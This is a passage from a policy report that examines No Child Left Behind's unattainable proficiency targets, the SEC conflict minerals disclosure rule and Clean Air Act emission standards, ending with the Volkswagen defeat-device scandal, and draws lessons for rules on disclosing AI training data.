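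States also decided how large a subgroup had to be before it counted. Some minimum was necessary to protect privacy and because tiny groups give unreliable results. Most states chose 30 to 40 pupils, but the range was 5 to 100. Alabama chose 40. More than 80% of its schools had Hispanic pupils, according to Carey, but only 8.7% had 40 or more, so in most schools Hispanic pupils did not count as a subgroup. Other states excluded pupils who had recently changed schools. In Wisconsin this removed 14% of fourth graders from the calculation in 2003.

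Finally, schools could appeal. The federal government let only 1% of scores come from alternative tests for pupils with disabilities, and refused Texas's request to phase in that limit. Texas ignored the refusal and approved appeals from 1,718 schools in 2003, which kept 22% of the state's schools from failing.

### Failure rates from 1% to 82%

In the first year, 32% of the country's schools failed, including 1% of those in Iowa and 82% of those in Florida. Davidson and colleagues compared states' 2004 failure rates with their pupils' scores and found little connection. A difference of one percentage point in a state's mathematics pass rate was associated with a difference of only 0.1 points in the share of schools making adequate progress, too small to distinguish from chance. For English, the difference was 0.2 points, barely distinguishable from chance.

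The weak connection is partly a product of the law, which based each state's starting targets on that state's own earlier results. But the starting points don't explain cases such as Louisiana and Florida, whose targets differed by less than 7 percentage points while their failure rates differed by more than 75. Florida counted small subgroups and used no confidence intervals. Louisiana also counted small subgroups, but its confidence intervals were wide enough that most of them passed.

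No single device decided the outcome. States with 99% intervals had a slightly higher average failure rate across 2004 and 2005 than states with 95% intervals (24% against 21%), because other rules offset the effect of the wider intervals. Iowa's 1% failure rate was probably due in part to a mistake. When Davidson and colleagues applied Iowa's own formula to its data, they found more failing schools than the state had reported, and they learned that the official responsible for the ratings had been on leave with an injury in the summer of 2004.

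Alabama shows how the devices could accumulate. Carey traced its ratings year by year.

| School year | Schools passing | Districts passing | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–04 | 23% | 0% | 99% confidence intervals |
| 2004–05 | 53% | 68% | A district fails only if it misses in the same subject in elementary, middle and high school, two years running; a three-year average can replace a low participation rate |
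| 2005–06 | 88% | 100% | Half credit for pupils one level below proficient; a further allowance for pupils with disabilities |

The half credit was generous because nearly everyone qualified for it. In fourth-grade reading, 99.7% of Alabama's pupils had reached at least the level below proficient, so a school where 70% passed would score 85%. Test scores rose only modestly in these years. Some of the first jump had a better cause, though, since low participation was the most common reason for failure in 2004 and many schools then got more pupils to take the tests. (Davidson and colleagues put Alabama's failure rate in 2004 at 68%, lower than the 77% that Carey's figures imply.)

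Alabama made these changes openly. The US Department of Education approved each one in the table and had encouraged the state to look for further flexibility. The department refused some requests, including one to raise the minimum subgroup size again, which arrived just as the press was reporting how many minority pupils such minimums left out. Once the department had approved a change for one state, it had difficulty refusing the others. Eighteen states asked for the lenient rule on districts the year after Tennessee got it.

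### Later deadlines and easier tests

The Center on Education Policy, a research and advocacy group, found in 2008 that 23 states had planned small gains in the early years and jumps of up to 10 percentage points a year as 2014 approached. *States Starting Slowly on NCLB Proficiency Goals to Face Crunch, Report Says* (Samuels, 2008) gives the example of California, where the target for English in elementary and middle schools was 24.4% in 2006–07 and was then due to rise by almost 11 points a year. Another 25 states and the District of Columbia had spread their gains more evenly, but the center expected most of them to miss the final target too.

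Carey thinks the states that waited were betting that Congress would rewrite the law before the steep increases began. Mitchell Chester, a former senior education official in Ohio, said the state expected schools to need several years to improve their teaching and curriculum, after which scores would rise faster. Either motive would produce the same schedule, so we can't infer a state's motive from its schedule. Chester also said that the 100% target discouraged states from raising their standards, because a harder test would make the target harder to reach.

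Some states seem to have made their tests easier. *NCES Finds States Lowered 'Proficiency' Bar* (Viadero, 2009) reports on a federal study that placed 47 states' passing scores on the scale of the national exam, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Between 2005 and 2007, states lowered their standards in at least 26 instances and raised them in 12. These figures count instances rather than states, and *Education Week* corrected an early version of the article that said most states had lowered their standards. In eighth-grade mathematics, 16 states lowered their standards and four raised them.

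The federal researchers did not say that states had done this to meet the target. Andrew Ho, a testing expert at Harvard, pointed out that most states had not changed their passing scores. If pupils improve faster on the state test than on the national one, the state's standard appears to fall even though no official has changed it. That could happen because teachers prepare pupils specifically for the state test, which is a different problem from lowering the standard. Wyoming had replaced its whole testing system, and its official in charge of the national exam said the two years weren't comparable.

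### How the target ended

The pressure still increased. In *The Impact of Intensifying State Accountability Pressures on Student Achievement*, Wong, Wing and colleagues (2018) applied nearly every state's rules for each year from 2003 to 2011 to the same sample of 3,831 schools, so any difference in the result came from the rules. The average share of schools that would have failed rose from 40% to 55%. Over the same period, the share of eighth graders who had to pass in the average state rose from under half to about three quarters. Much of that increase was nominal, because the required standard, adjusted for test difficulty, rose by only about one point on the national exam's scale in eighth grade and three or four points in fourth grade.

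Congress began to revise the law in 2007 but did not finish. In 2012 the Obama administration began to grant states waivers in exchange for other reforms, first to ten states and eventually to more than forty. A school in a state with a waiver could avoid a failing label even if some of its pupils were not proficient in 2014. In 2015 Congress replaced the law with the Every Student Succeeds Act, which kept the annual tests but returned many decisions about how to judge schools and what to do about weak ones to states and local authorities.

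Officials never applied the 100% target nationwide as written, so the states that had postponed their gains had judged the politics correctly, whatever their motives.

### What pupils learned

If the states had only rewritten their definitions of proficiency, scores on the national exam should not have changed. Dee and Jacob (2010) tested this in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*. Simply comparing scores before and after 2002 would not have isolated the law's influence, because it took effect everywhere at once, in the aftermath of a recession and soon after a change in national standards for teaching mathematics.

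Many states had already adopted similar systems during the 1990s, with tests, published results and possible sanctions, so the new law changed little in those states and a great deal in the rest. Dee and Jacob compared the two groups. They estimated each group's trend in scores before 2002 and measured how far later scores departed from it. They calculated the effect by 2007 as the extra departure in the newly regulated states compared with the others, adding any sudden jump in scores to five years of any change in yearly growth. Their preferred version also accounted for how many years each state had gone without such a system.

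The law raised fourth graders' mathematics scores by about 7 points, or 0.23 standard deviations, enough to lift a pupil from the middle of the old distribution to about the 59th percentile. Scores rose in all five areas of mathematics on the exam, from algebra to measurement. In eighth grade the average gain was smaller and could have been chance, but pupils from low-income families and Hispanic pupils clearly improved. Dee and Jacob found no reliable gain in fourth-grade reading. They called that effect uncertain rather than zero, because reading scores had moved so erratically before 2002 that their method was poorly suited to measuring it.

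Teaching to the test is unlikely to explain these results, because teachers had no reason to prepare pupils for the national exam. The researchers also found no significant changes in poverty, income or the share of pupils excluded from the exam that might explain the gains. An earlier study by Jaekyung Lee used a similar comparison of states and concluded that the law had no effect, but it had data only to 2005 and used a narrower definition of which states already had strong systems.

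Practice changed as well. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) estimates that the law raised school districts' spending by nearly $600 per pupil, an increase that federal money did not match. Districts that only wanted to look compliant would be unlikely to spend so much of their own money. More teachers had master's degrees. Teachers also moved time from science and social studies to the tested subjects, especially reading, although science scores on the national exam did not measurably fall.

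Dee and Jacob found signs that the newly regulated states, where mathematics improved most, had also lowered their passing standards in fourth-grade mathematics by 8 to 10 points on the national scale between 2003 and 2007. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. If it is roughly right, real improvement and lower standards occurred in the same states, and a researcher would have needed to look at both the rules and the national exam to avoid concluding that the states were merely cheating or that the law was simply a success.

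Neither result shows that an unattainable target helped. After 2002 the 100% goal applied to both groups of states, so the comparison largely cancels out any effect of the goal itself and measures the effect of introducing tests, public ratings and sanctions. The gains also came by 2007, seven years before the deadline, when the yearly targets were still within reach of most schools. Wong and colleagues, whose data run to 2011, found that making the rules stricter added little. The average state's tightening raised eighth-grade mathematics scores by 0.43 points, or 0.05 standard deviations, and had no clear effect in fourth grade.

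### Pupils far from the passing line

A rule that counts only passes gives schools a reason to neglect some pupils. Suppose 55 of a school's 100 pupils would pass and this year's target is 60%. The easiest way to comply is to coach the five pupils just below the passing score. Extra help for a pupil who is four years behind, or for one who would pass anyway, won't change this year's count.

The evidence on whether this happened is mixed. Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach's *Left Behind by Design* (2010) found that Chicago pupils near the passing line improved after the law took effect, while the weakest pupils did the same or worse. John Krieg's *Are Students Left Behind?* (2008) found that in Washington State, both the weakest and the strongest pupils did worse when their school faced sanctions. But Dale Ballou and Matthew Springer studied a test without consequences in seven states and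 found modest gains in mathematics, largest for weaker pupils.

Dee and Jacob's national results are also evidence against widespread neglect. In fourth-grade mathematics, pupils at the 10th percentile, nearly all of whom were well below their state's passing score, gained at least as much as those in the middle. Pupils at the 90th percentile, who were in no danger of failing, gained only about 4 points less than those at the 10th. An average across states can hide neglect in particular cities, so the Chicago finding may well be right for Chicago. But the incentive alone doesn't show that every school behaved that way.

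### What carries over to companies

Because fifty states applied the same target, researchers could compare strict rules with lenient ones and new systems with old ones, which is seldom possible when one regulator writes one rule. The comparisons give good evidence that authorities who cannot reach a target will change how it is measured, and that such changes can spread once a regulator approves the first. They also show that real improvement is still possible when this happens. Meyer and Rowan expected organizations under such pressure to hide their results, but here the law forced schools to publish them, and much of what changed was in the formulas.

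The evidence is a weaker guide to private technology companies. State education departments did most of the redefining, and they were both subject to the federal law and in charge of the rules for their own schools. An AI company can influence a standards committee but can't set its own legal passing score. Public schools also can't withdraw from the market or drop a product that fails, and they don't have shareholders who might prefer a fine to an expensive repair. Their staff may care about pupils' learning for its own sake, which could account for some of the gains in mathematics. A company's engineers may care just as much about the quality of their data, but the school results aren't evidence either way.

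The national exam is the hardest part to reproduce for AI training data. It existed before the law, it covered most states, and schools had nothing to gain by manipulating it, so researchers could tell whether pupils were better taught or the tests were easier. A regulator would need to measure errors in the data with a method that developers had no part in designing, and to start before the rule took effect.

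## Company filings: the demand to trace conflict minerals

Since 2013, manufacturers listed in the United States have had to look into the origin of the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products, and most still can't find it. These metals go into solder, phone capacitors, drill bits and jewelry, among other things. All four come partly from the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), where about 120 armed groups were active in 2020, and some of those groups raise money by taxing miners. Congress wanted to cut off that money. Companies have filed public reports every year since 2014, and these show what private firms do when they have to report facts they don't have.

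### What companies have to find out

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law of July 2010, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises listed companies, to write a disclosure rule on conflict minerals. The SEC adopted the rule in August 2012. It does not forbid anyone to buy the minerals, but its supporters hoped that publicity would make companies put pressure on their suppliers.

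GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the last of 18 reports on the subject from Congress's audit office, describes the procedure. A company checks whether any of the four metals is necessary to a product it makes or hires others to make. If so, it conducts a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry" into whether the metal came from the DRC or a neighboring country. If it has reason to believe the metal may have come from there and may not be scrap, it must follow a recognized due diligence framework to trace the metal's source and chain of custody and find out whether the trade benefited armed groups. The company then publishes a report.

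### How ore loses its origin

Ore from a small Congolese mine usually passes through several traders before it reaches a smelter, which melts it together with ore from other places. Before smelting, the rock around tin, tantalum and tungsten can help identify where they came from, but afterwards a buyer can't tell one mine's tin from another's. Gold is harder to trace even before refining, because people can easily separate it from the rock and melt it, and a smuggler can carry a valuable amount by hand.

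Tracing schemes therefore concentrate on the route from mine to smelter. At an approved mine, workers bag the ore and attach an identifying tag, which stays on the bag until export. A phone maker at the other end of the chain seldom deals with smelters, so it sends a questionnaire to its suppliers, who question their own suppliers in turn. One company may have about 1,000 suppliers in many tiers, according to GAO, and some electronic parts go back and forth between the same two or three factories before they move on. Apple worked with at least 200 suppliers and 242 smelters and refineries, according to *80% Of Companies Don't Know If Their Products Contain Conflict Minerals* (Kim and Davis, 2017). Some suppliers also give answers that cover everything they sell, so a buyer may receive a list of smelters that had nothing to do with the parts it bought.

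Smelters are the obvious place to check because there are relatively few of them. Industry programs audit smelters' purchasing and publish lists of those that pass. But smelters treat their sources as trade secrets, and some programs reveal only a combined list of countries for all the smelters they audit. A company can then learn that its smelter passed the audit without learning where its own tin came from.

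### "Undeterminable" as a permitted answer

The SEC expected that many companies would be unable to trace their minerals, and its 2012 rule temporarily allowed them to say so. If a company could not establish where its minerals came from or whether they had financed armed groups, it could describe its products as "DRC conflict undeterminable", and it did not need an outside audit for those products. Large companies could use the label in their reports on 2013 and 2014, and small ones for two years longer. After that, a company that still didn't know would have to say that its products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

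That stricter stage never took effect. In April 2014 a federal appeals court held that making companies describe their products in this way violated their First Amendment right to free speech. SEC staff then issued guidance that companies need not use any of the labels, and that they needed an audit only if they chose to call a product conflict free. Companies could therefore keep reporting, now with no time limit, that they could not determine whether their products were conflict free.

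The standard for the first inquiry is also loose. The SEC did not specify the steps and required only that the inquiry be "reasonably designed" and "conducted in good faith". A company can rely on reasonably reliable statements about which facilities processed its minerals and where they came from. The audit doesn't establish the minerals' origin either. As GAO describes it, the auditor judges whether the company's procedures fit the framework and were carried out as described. An auditor could approve a company's report without knowing which country its gold came from, which is the kind of auditing that Power described.

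Any company can meet the rule, in this report's terms, by making a reasonable inquiry and reporting that the inquiry failed. Certifying a product as conflict free is much harder, but a few companies have done it.

### What companies reported

Kim and Davis's *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability* (2016) examined which companies could vouch for their supply chains, using all the reports that the SEC received in 2014 and 2015, about 1,300 a year, according to Journalist's Resource's *Conflict Minerals* (2016). Almost 80% of companies could not determine where their minerals came from, and only 1% could certify their products as free of conflict minerals "with great certainty", in the words of Business Ethics' *Conflict Minerals and Firms’ Ignorance Over Their Supply Chains*. Companies that operated in many countries, or had large and dispersed supply chains, were less likely to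 declare their products conflict free, which suggests that simple supply chains helped more than size or resources did.

Large companies could trace their minerals if they put in enough work. Intel announced in 2014 that its new microprocessors were conflict free, after its staff had spent several years visiting smelters and persuading them to accept audits. Intel's success makes it harder for other electronics companies to argue that certification was impossible.

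For its 2024 report, GAO analyzed a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports companies filed in 2023, with a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. GAO estimated that 97% of companies said they had made the first inquiry and 94% said they had done due diligence.

| What companies concluded about their minerals | After the first inquiry | After due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| May have come from the DRC or its neighbors | 47% | 33% |
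| Did not come from there | 15% | 0% |
| Came only from scrap or recycling | 1% | 0% |
| Could not determine | 33% | 62% |
| No clear answer | 4% | 5% |

The first three rows add up to 63% of companies with a preliminary answer, yet most companies that looked further ended without one, because the two steps have different standards. A company can easily conclude that its tin "may" have come from the region if one of its smelters buys there, but that doesn't establish where the tin in its own products came from. Since 94% of companies did due diligence, roughly ten of the hundred must have done it after concluding that their minerals came from elsewhere or from scrap. None of them repeated that conclusion afterwards, so they may have been too confident at first.

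None of the 100 companies called its products conflict free. By the 3/n rule for samples with no cases, the true share is probably below 3%, which is consistent with Kim and Davis's 1%. Only seven of the 1,017 companies filed an outside audit, and at least one of those seven did not claim to be conflict free. Of the companies that did due diligence, 15% said they could determine whether their minerals had financed armed groups, and all of that 15% said the minerals had not.

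Tracing has improved somewhat. The share of companies with a preliminary answer about where their minerals came from rose from 49% in 2015 to 63% in 2023. The increase was due to more companies reporting that their minerals may have come from the DRC or its neighbors. That answer obliges a company to investigate further, so the increase is better evidence of effort than a rise in denials would have been.

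### What happened in eastern Congo

GAO compared violence before and after July 2010 in the parts of eastern DRC that the law was most likely to affect and in parts it was less likely to affect. It controlled for mineral prices, rainfall, past violence and fixed differences between areas. It found no sign that violence had fallen by the end of 2022. In affected territories with small, informal gold mines, the rule was associated with a 43% to 95% increase in the chance of a violent event in any given month, relative to the average for 2004 to 2010. Territories with tin, tantalum and tungsten mines showed no similar increase. Violence in the neighboring countries changed about as much as in other poor countries.

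The likely explanation is that armed groups moved to gold, which is harder to trace. Most Congolese gold goes to jewelry markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the SEC's rule does not reach. Jeffrey Bloem, in *Good Intentions Gone Bad?* (2023), also found evidence that the law reduced the number of workers at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines by 42% to 51%. He suggests that miners who lost their income had more reason to join an armed group.

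The SEC disputed much of this, objecting that GAO blamed the disclosure rule for the effects of the Act, used questionable data on violence, left out studies with different results, and inferred causes from correlations. GAO counted from July 2010, two years before the rule existed and four years before the first filings. Other events in between included a boycott of Congolese minerals and a ban on informal mining that Congo's president imposed in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011.

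GAO replied that companies and governments had acted in anticipation of the rule, so the boycott and the ban were part of its effect. It revised its model, repeated the analysis without the years after 2016, when violence surged, and got similar results. It also softened its wording to describe associations rather than causes. This is a good defense of the analysis as a measure of the whole policy, but a weaker one as a measure of the filings alone. A president's ban on mining is very different from a questionnaire about electronic parts, and GAO used the area of the ban to help choose its affected territories. *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik and colleagues, 2024) found that once companies began filing in 2014, conflict became less likely around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines and more likely around gold mines. GAO criticized another part of that study for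 having no data from before 2010, but the contrast between gold and the other metals appears whichever starting date researchers use.

There is some evidence of better conditions at the mines themselves. *Evaluating Due Diligence Programs for Conflict Minerals* (2020), by the Project on Resources and Governance and others, found that households near mines with tracing schemes reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers but did not feel safer. By 2023, armed groups, army units or criminal networks were interfering at 35% of small tin, tantalum and tungsten mines and 55% of small gold mines. It is unclear how much of this difference is due to tracing, because gold attracts armed groups anyway.

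### Companies that did not inquire and companies that learned little

Policy-practice decoupling here would mean filing a report without making a serious inquiry. The filings are poor evidence of how often this happens, because they are the companies' own accounts and GAO did not verify them. A company that sends out the industry's standard questionnaire and ignores the answers can write nearly the same report as one that pursues every supplier. Of the companies that surveyed their suppliers, 93% used the same template, and of those that did due diligence, 94% used the same international framework. Meyer and Rowan would have expected this uniformity, but it is also practical, since a supplier with a hundred customers can fill in one form for all of them.

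Some details do suggest that companies read what they received. An estimated 43% complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers, which they could hardly have noticed without reading them. One company said it had removed every smelter that did not meet an audit program's standards, which is costly, and 42 companies reported on cobalt although the rule doesn't cover it. But the number of filings fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022. The SEC attributes this to mergers and companies leaving the stock market, among other things, but people in the industry told GAO that some companies had stopped filing because they did not expect to be punished.

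Means-ends decoupling is much better documented. Most companies reported that they had followed the procedure but had not learned where their minerals came from. When a company does get an answer, it may be false. The campaign group Global Witness reported in 2022 that the most widely used tracing scheme had let ore from unapproved mines, some occupied by armed groups, be tagged as if it came from approved ones. Armed groups can also survive without income from minerals. M23, a rebel group that Rwanda supports, earned an average of $27,000 a month at one border crossing by taxing people who carried goods out of the country on foot.

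Companies can avoid much of this uncertainty by not buying from the region. They can then say clearly that their minerals came from elsewhere, but the miners bear most of the harm. In a June letter to President Trump, two leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) quoted a Rwandan official's complaint that the rule had produced an "Africa-free" market rather than a "conflict-free" one.

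The letter also cites a 2015 estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance. Divided among the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014, that is about $540,000 and 4,500 hours each, or a little over two years of work for one person. That is a lot to spend on ceremonial compliance, but probably too little for a large manufacturer to trace every part back to a mine.

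Contrary to Meyer and Rowan's prediction, most companies admitted in public filings, year after year, that they had failed to trace their minerals. This did them little harm, because nearly every other company admitted it too and regulators accepted it. The rule therefore gave companies little reason to lie about their minerals, but it also put little pressure on them to find out more.

### The rule in 2026

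In April 2017, SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that reported only on the first inquiry and left out due diligence. This does not bind the SEC, which could still enforce the whole rule. Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1 2026* reports no notable change since then, so companies still had to file basic reports in 2026. People in the industry say some companies still report more than this because their customers expect it.

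The rule's critics have become more influential. In 2024 SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda used it as an example of why "social change through financial disclosure regulation does not usually work" (quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End*). In January 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 30 to 24 for a bill to repeal the requirements, but the full House had not voted on it by mid-June, according to the bill's history on wtfvote.us (2026). In their letter, the committee leaders asked Trump to end, revise or waive the rule without waiting for Congress. They argued that it drove American firms out of Central Africa and left the minerals to China. They also pointed out that the Department of Commerce had been unable to tell which smelters' minerals financed armed groups.

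### Ore and web text

Training mixes text even more thoroughly than a smelter mixes ore, so anyone who wants to know where a model's text came from has to rely on records made before training. Like the tags on ore, those records can be wrong or missing. The wrongly licensed reposts that worried the Common Pile's developers are like ore from an unapproved mine with a genuine tag, and the image collections without web addresses that the Apertus team found are like untagged ore. A company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's language model is in roughly the same position as the phone maker, because it can question its supplier but can't inspect the source.

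A model developer is often in a much better position to trace its data than a manufacturer is to trace its minerals. If it runs its own crawler, it collects pages directly from the source, with no smuggler in between to disguise their origin, and can record each page's address and the date of copying at almost no cost. But an address doesn't show who wrote the text or whether they agreed to its use. Tin comes from one mine in one country, whereas a forum page may contain the words of fifty people, some of them quoting others.

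Avoiding a source also has different effects in the two industries. A manufacturer can replace Congolese tin with Indonesian tin and sell the same phone, while Congolese miners lose their income. If a developer leaves out a medical publisher's articles, the publisher loses no income, because it was not being paid for the copying, but the developer's model may be worse at answering medical questions. Developers therefore have less reason than manufacturers to drop a doubtful source, and more reason to be vague about its origin.

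This matters for any rule on disclosing training data that lets developers answer "unknown". A regulator could reasonably accept that answer for a ten-year-old image collection whose makers kept no web addresses, but refuse it for pages the developer's own crawler copied last year.

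## Histories in which an unattainable standard changed practice or was repaired

The Clean Air Act amendments of December 1970 set exhaust limits that no car then on sale could meet, and banned the sale of new models that exceeded them. A company covered by the conflict minerals rule can report every year that it could not find out where its tin came from, but American carmakers had no such option. The amendments are the best-known example of technology forcing, which means setting a standard beyond present technology to make industry invent the means of meeting it. Carmakers met the standard years late. An older American law, the Delaney Clause of 1958, banned cancer-causing food additives at any dose, and Congress had to replace part of it.

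### A 90% cut in exhaust

The 1970 law required emissions of hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide to fall by at least 90% from 1970 levels by model year 1975, and nitrogen oxides by 90% from 1971 levels by model year 1976. A car had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles. The law's main sponsor, Senator Edmund Muskie, accepted that industries would be "asked to do what seems to be impossible at the present time" (quoted in National Research Council, *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions*, 2006).

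The industry said the law would be ruinous. Lee Iacocca, then an executive at Ford, warned in 1970 of "irreparable damage to the American economy" (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007, *Innovation and Technology Policy*). Congress had some reason to discount such warnings, because in 1969 the Justice Department had sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls. The settlement barred them from sharing emission research. According to Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, this created an information vacuum when the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to judge what was feasible.

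Engineers had found by 1959 that they could clean exhaust by passing it over a catalyst, so Time magazine was only partly right when it wrote in 1973 that Congress had tried to legislate into being technology that did not exist. A catalytic converter holds small amounts of metals such as platinum, on which the pollutants react to form harmless gases. But lead from gasoline coats the metals and disables them, and nobody had shown that a converter would last 50,000 miles in ordinary cars. The National Research Council reserves the term "technology forcing" for cases like this, in which a method has worked in experiments but nobody has developed it for wide commercial use.

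The law also let carmakers ask the EPA for a single one-year suspension. To get it, they had to show that effective technology was not available, and the EPA had to find that they had tried in good faith and that a delay was essential to the public interest. The National Academy of Sciences would study feasibility independently.

### International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus

Volvo applied for a suspension in March 1972, and Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and the truck maker International Harvester soon followed. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused all five in May. He had data on 500 test vehicles, 116 of them run by companies that made catalysts and other control devices. Only one vehicle had met the 1975 limits, and none had been driven 50,000 miles.

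Ruckelshaus relied on a prediction that his staff made by multiplying each company's emissions at 4,000 miles by a "deterioration factor" to estimate emissions at 50,000. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found too many unexplained assumptions in this method. For Ford, the EPA had used factors of about 0.8, so it expected exhaust to get cleaner as the car aged. The National Academy had used 2.5. The limit was 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile. A car that emitted 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 at 50,000 on the EPA's assumption and 0.75 on the Academy's. General Motors had done little testing with the best type of converter, so the EPA calculated how GM's cars would perform with converters that other companies had tested, mostly on Fords.

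The court then compared the harm each possible mistake could do. An unnecessary delay would do little environmental harm, because 1974 cars already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbons and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. Wrongly refusing a delay could leave manufacturers with no cars they could legally sell. The court did not believe the government would shut down an industry on which about one in seven American jobs depended. It thought the EPA would more likely relax the standard at the last minute, which would hurt whichever company had prepared best. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and would have been left with more expensive, worse-performing cars while its rival sold cars built to the weaker limit.

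This is a serious problem for any rule that regulators may relax, because a company that expects them to do so has a reason to fall behind. The court nonetheless saw the one-year suspension as a "safety valve" that made it easier to hold firm afterwards. It sent the decision back to the EPA in February 1973. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges could evaluate the statistics. He would have required the EPA to let companies challenge its methods before the agency decided.

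### Delays and catalysts

Ruckelshaus granted the extra year in April 1973, in a ruling reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). Every manufacturer still maintained that catalysts were not ready. Chrysler predicted that a large percentage would fail in customers' hands. Ford and General Motors were less pessimistic and proposed introducing them in California first. Ruckelshaus agreed, letting California apply its own stricter limits on hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides and adding a federal limit on carbon monoxide. Together, these limits would require converters on all passenger cars shipped there, about a tenth of national sales. He thought most models sold elsewhere could meet their looser limits without converters.

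The table gives federal limits in grams per mile, except for the typical emissions in the first row and California's own 1975 limits for hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides.

| Cars | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| 1974 models | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1975 interim, outside California | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1975 interim, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
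| Original targets for 1975 and 1976 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| 1981 models | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 1994 models | 0.25 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

Carmakers went further than Ruckelshaus had expected. About 81% of new cars in model year 1975 had oxidizing catalysts, which treat hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, compared with none the year before. Carmakers probably chose catalysts because the main alternative, adjusting how the engine burned fuel, had already made earlier models less fuel-efficient and less pleasant to drive.

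In 1974 Congress further postponed the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide targets to 1978, according to the EPA's timeline, *Milestones*. In 1977 it postponed them again, to 1980 and 1981, and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams to 1.0. Between these two acts, the president of General Motors told the *New York Times* that the government could "close the plants, put someone in jail, maybe me", but that his company would build its 1978 cars to the 1977 standards. New cars met the amended limits in 1981, mostly with three-way catalysts, which also remove nitrogen oxides, and computers that controlled the air-fuel mixture. The original nitrogen oxide limit took effect nationwide in 1994, eighteen years late.

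Japan enforced essentially the same limit much earlier. The Japanese government adopted the American targets in 1972, postponed the one for nitrogen oxides by two years and then refused to delay it further (Zhu, Takeishi and Yonekura, *The Timing of Technological Innovation*, 2006). From 1978 the limit was 0.25 grams per kilometer, or 0.4 grams per mile. Japanese companies had started the decade behind their American competitors in technology, but they had new models with three-way catalysts in June 1977, eight months after the General Motors president's remarks.

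In 1972 Honda, a small latecomer to carmaking, produced an engine that met the original American limits for 1975 by burning fuel more cleanly, without a converter. The design could not meet the stricter limits that followed, and Toyota and Nissan developed the lasting solution. But it gave Japanese officials a working example when the larger companies asked for delay, much as Intel's certified microprocessors later weakened other manufacturers' excuses about conflict minerals. Left-wing city governments also pressed the national government to hold firm. Japanese cars were generally smaller than American ones, which probably made the limits easier to meet. Even so, they are good evidence that by 1976 a lack of time, money or willingness held American manufacturers back more than the lack of a possible method did.

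### How much of the improvement the rule caused

The best evidence on the effect of car emission standards comes from *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, by Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, which assembles half a century of emission tests. New American cars emitted 83 grams of carbon monoxide per mile in the 1960s and half a gram in 2020. All three pollutants studied fell by more than 99%. To separate the effect of the standards from general progress, the paper compares California with the rest of the country, cars with light trucks, and one pollutant with another, because the limits for these groups tightened at different times. It concludes that the standards caused between 50% and 100% of the decline.

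A large effect is plausible because buyers seldom know how much their car pollutes, so carmakers had little commercial reason to clean up the exhaust. The EPA can also order a recall if cars several years old exceed the limits. Between 1975 and 2008, emission recalls covered about 16% of all vehicles sold, though some recalls were minor. Manufacturers responded by building in a safety margin.

The standards were an expensive way to get this result. Most exhaust pollution comes from vehicles more than 10 to 15 years old, and limits on new cars barely affect these vehicles. Stricter limits also make new cars more expensive, so people keep old ones longer, as the court had feared in 1973. Jacobsen and colleagues still estimate that the standards of the 2000s and 2010s brought benefits worth 10 to 15 times their cost.

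Evidence from patents is weaker. Lee and colleagues counted 2,108 emission-control patents between 1968 and 1998. Patenting was unusually high in the 1970s and 1990s, when limits were tightening, and fell in the 1980s, when they weren't. But the study's direct measure of regulatory pressure, the cost of compliance, had no significant relationship with patenting. The researchers think the quiet 1980s obscured the connection. A later article, *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011), found that both carmakers and their suppliers innovated under the standards. The suppliers' role matters because a company that sells catalysts profits from showing that a limit is achievable.

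The same carmakers largely escaped another demanding rule. In 1970 the federal highway safety agency ordered them to protect front-seat occupants automatically, in practice with airbags, by July 1973. General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976 and then gave up. Airbags became common only from the late 1980s. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, attribute the different outcomes to how the agencies implemented the two mandates. In earlier work they pointed out that the safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, while carmakers who wanted more than a short delay from the EPA had to persuade Congress. Lee and colleagues think this explanation gives too little weight to the technology, which required carmakers and suppliers to develop complicated systems together. Two cases are too few to decide between these explanations.

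### Volkswagen passes the test

In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of selling about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States with a defeat device, in this case software that ran the full emission controls only when it detected a test. The cars met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount on the road. Volkswagen then said about 11 million cars worldwide had such software. It eventually paid $22 billion in the United States over the scandal, according to Jacobsen and colleagues.

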